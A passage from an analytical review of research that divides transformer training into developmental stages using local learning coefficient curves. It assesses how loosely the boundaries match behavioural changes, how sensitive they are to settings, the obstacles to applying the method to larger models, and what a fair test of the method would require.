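Hoogland and colleagues say they found the boundaries first and then searched for changes that would validate them. This order keeps the boundaries from being fitted to the behaviour, but it still allows a choice of behavioural measures. Earlier studies of induction heads had already introduced the induction measures, which limits that choice somewhat. Hoogland and colleagues do not say whether they fixed the smoothing and tolerance before they knew when those measures changed. The stages were therefore matched to changes after training rather than predicted.

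Many of the matches are also loose. The five stages cover all of training, so any change must happen during one of them, and it is evidence for a boundary only if it begins or ends there. If a change fell at random between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale, it would have about a 22% chance of lying within a factor of 1.2 of one of the language model's four boundaries, and about a 42% chance of lying within a factor of 1.5. Among ten unrelated measures, about two would therefore be expected to match a boundary within a factor of 1.2 by chance, and about four within a factor of 1.5.

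Some changes also occur within stages, with no boundary to mark them. In the language model, the heads that later form the induction circuit began to read from one another during LM2. In the regression transformer, the ability to improve predictions using later examples stopped growing at about step 23,000, midway through LR2. Performance on unusually scaled inputs suggested further stages within LR2 and LR3. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus, so these omissions do not contradict their claim. But a flat or steadily rising curve is therefore no evidence that nothing important is happening.

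False alarms are harder to count, because an unexplained boundary may correspond to a change nobody has thought to measure. Possible false alarms include the downturn at step 400 in the one-layer model and the extra boundaries in LM5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a sudden transition in a measure of the whole network does not require an abrupt change in any component, so researchers may look inside the network and find only gradual development. Curves for single heads help locate a change, but they have the same problems of interpretation.

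#### What the curve adds

The loss curve already shows the regression transformer's first two stage boundaries, but it doesn't clearly show the last two or the language model's, so the LLC curve adds information.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but only for the regression transformer. They conclude that the Hessian reveals just one of the four boundaries. Curvature began to rise at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at step 126,000. It also peaked at about step 20,000, near the point where the network stopped getting better at using later examples, but the LLC curve has no boundary there. If the only test is agreement with LLC boundaries, this peak counts as a failure of the Hessian, when the Hessian may have detected a change that the LLC missed.

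Measures designed for a particular behaviour, such as the bigram score, take less compute than the LLC and are easier to interpret, but unlike the LLC they require researchers to know what to look for. *Dead-Direction Signatures* proposes several measures, based on a network's activations and gradients, that take little compute and do not require this knowledge, but it leaves finding plateaus to the LLC.

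#### Whether the boundaries depend on the settings

Neither study tests whether the boundaries in its curve move when γ and nβ change. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* notes that research on transformers has varied β mainly to tune the sampler and has hardly studied its effect on the estimates. In the paper's theory, raising β makes rarer bigrams count towards the estimate. This could matter for the boundary at step 900, because a network that has learned the common bigrams may still be learning the rare ones. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made that plateau more prominent, since individual bigrams are much less frequent with a larger vocabulary.

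Changing γ can create or remove a boundary even when λ is constant. Suppose a network has 100 steep directions and 200 shallow ones, whose curvatures change over three checkpoints.

| | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the 100 directions | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Curvature of the 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Estimate at nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 | 41 | 43 | 23 |
| Estimate at nβ = 21.7, γ = 1 | 68 | 118 | 139 |
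| True λ | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With the language model's settings, the curve has a maximum at the second checkpoint, which the rule would mark as a boundary. With the weaker spring, the curve rises throughout. Both curves respond to real changes in the loss landscape, but the rule would divide training differently for each.

Step size can matter as well, as Hitchcock and Hoogland found when they used plain SGLD to track a single attention head through training.

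### Larger models

The two-layer model, with 3.4 million weights, appears to be the largest language model whose training anyone has divided into stages with the plateau rule. No independent group appears to have repeated the division on another language model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* applied the estimator to checkpoints of much larger Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, but its purpose was to study compression. The independent study of Pythia-1B also covered many checkpoints, but it estimated the coefficients of separate components and did not look for plateaus in a curve for the whole network.

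Computing time is one obstacle. The original curve for the two-layer model took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 hours to train the model. Each checkpoint needed 20 chains of 200 steps, so 13 checkpoints required more steps than the entire training run. With fewer chains, the additional runs took about 2 hours each on TPUs, Google's AI processors, compared with 1.5 hours for training. The regression transformer needed up to 72 processor-hours per run.

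Estimation could take a smaller share of training compute for larger models, because they train on much more data. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens. One estimate with 4,000 sampling steps and the small model's batches would process about 0.4 billion tokens, or 0.14% as many, and 500 estimates would process about 70% as many. This assumes that chains of the same length are long enough for a larger network, which nobody has established.

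The spacing of public checkpoints is another obstacle to replication. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step processes about 2 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as in the small model. If induction heads formed after the same number of tokens, LM4 would last from about step 435 to step 870, and the only checkpoint in that range would be step 512. The compression study's checkpoints begin at step 2,000, after LM4 would have ended. A smooth curve through points this far apart could not locate the stage boundaries, so a proper replication would require training a new model and saving checkpoints more often.

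*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* offers indirect evidence from Pythia. It used samples of the weights to measure how training on one token would affect the loss on another. The theory predicted that these influences could peak or change sign at a transition. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. This timing is in line with an earlier study of when Pythia's induction circuit forms, so although the theory predicted the kind of change, researchers already knew about the transition.

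The same paper reports a more demanding test on a small language model. Giving repeated patterns more weight when the induction circuit began to form made induction heads develop much faster than doing so earlier. This supports using sampled model weights to find when particular data matter, but it does not test the LLC curve, because influences are covariances between losses and need not change when the LLC does.

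Several groups have found phases in larger models without the LLC:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found largely consistent learning phases. It summarised the runs with hidden Markov models, which assign each checkpoint to one of a few states, and a model fitted to smaller networks could predict the sequence of states in larger ones.
- *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) identified phases from the probabilities that models assign to words.
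- *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found three phases in the geometry of internal representations, using Pythia models with at least 1 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion.
- *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used the way representations change from layer to layer, and placed a transition in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512.

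These studies make it more plausible that larger models also develop in phases, but they do not show that an LLC curve would reveal the same phases. The last of these transitions, measured in tokens, corresponds to roughly steps 5,000 to 10,000 of the small model, an interval that contains two of its stage boundaries. This overlap is weak support, because an interval that wide, placed at random on the logarithmic scale, would contain at least one boundary about 40% of the time. The batch sizes and architectures also differ.

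### What a fair test would require

Hoogland and colleagues present their results as two case studies and do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way. They also say that they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and the changes in structure. Treating the method as a detector, rather than as a description of two networks, would require an experiment along these lines:

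1. Choose the sampler settings, smoothing and tolerance on some training runs, and apply them unchanged to new ones.
2. List the events to detect, and decide how close a boundary must be to count as a match, before calculating the new curves.
3. Count both the events without a boundary and the boundaries without an event.
4. Compare the matches with those from randomly placed boundaries, and with boundaries that the same rule finds in the loss, the size of the weights and the trace of the Hessian.
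5. Repeat the estimates with several values of nβ and γ, and record which boundaries remain.

Comparing training runs would provide a further check. If a boundary reflects the formation of induction heads, it should come later in runs where the heads form later. Five runs are barely enough to test this, because the agreement would be significant at the 5% level only if ranking the runs by boundary and by head formation gave the same order, or orders that differed by one swap of neighbouring runs. A larger set of runs would also show whether the timing of the boundary depends on when the heads form or whether the boundary just appears at a typical point in training.

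Deliberately changing when the induction circuit forms would be even more informative. *Patterning* made the circuit form earlier, later or not at all by changing the weight of certain tokens in training. Estimating the LLC throughout such runs would show whether the boundary at the start of LM4 moves with the circuit and disappears when the circuit never forms. The researchers should choose the tokens without using the sampler, for example by finding repeated sequences directly in the text, so that the test isn't circular.
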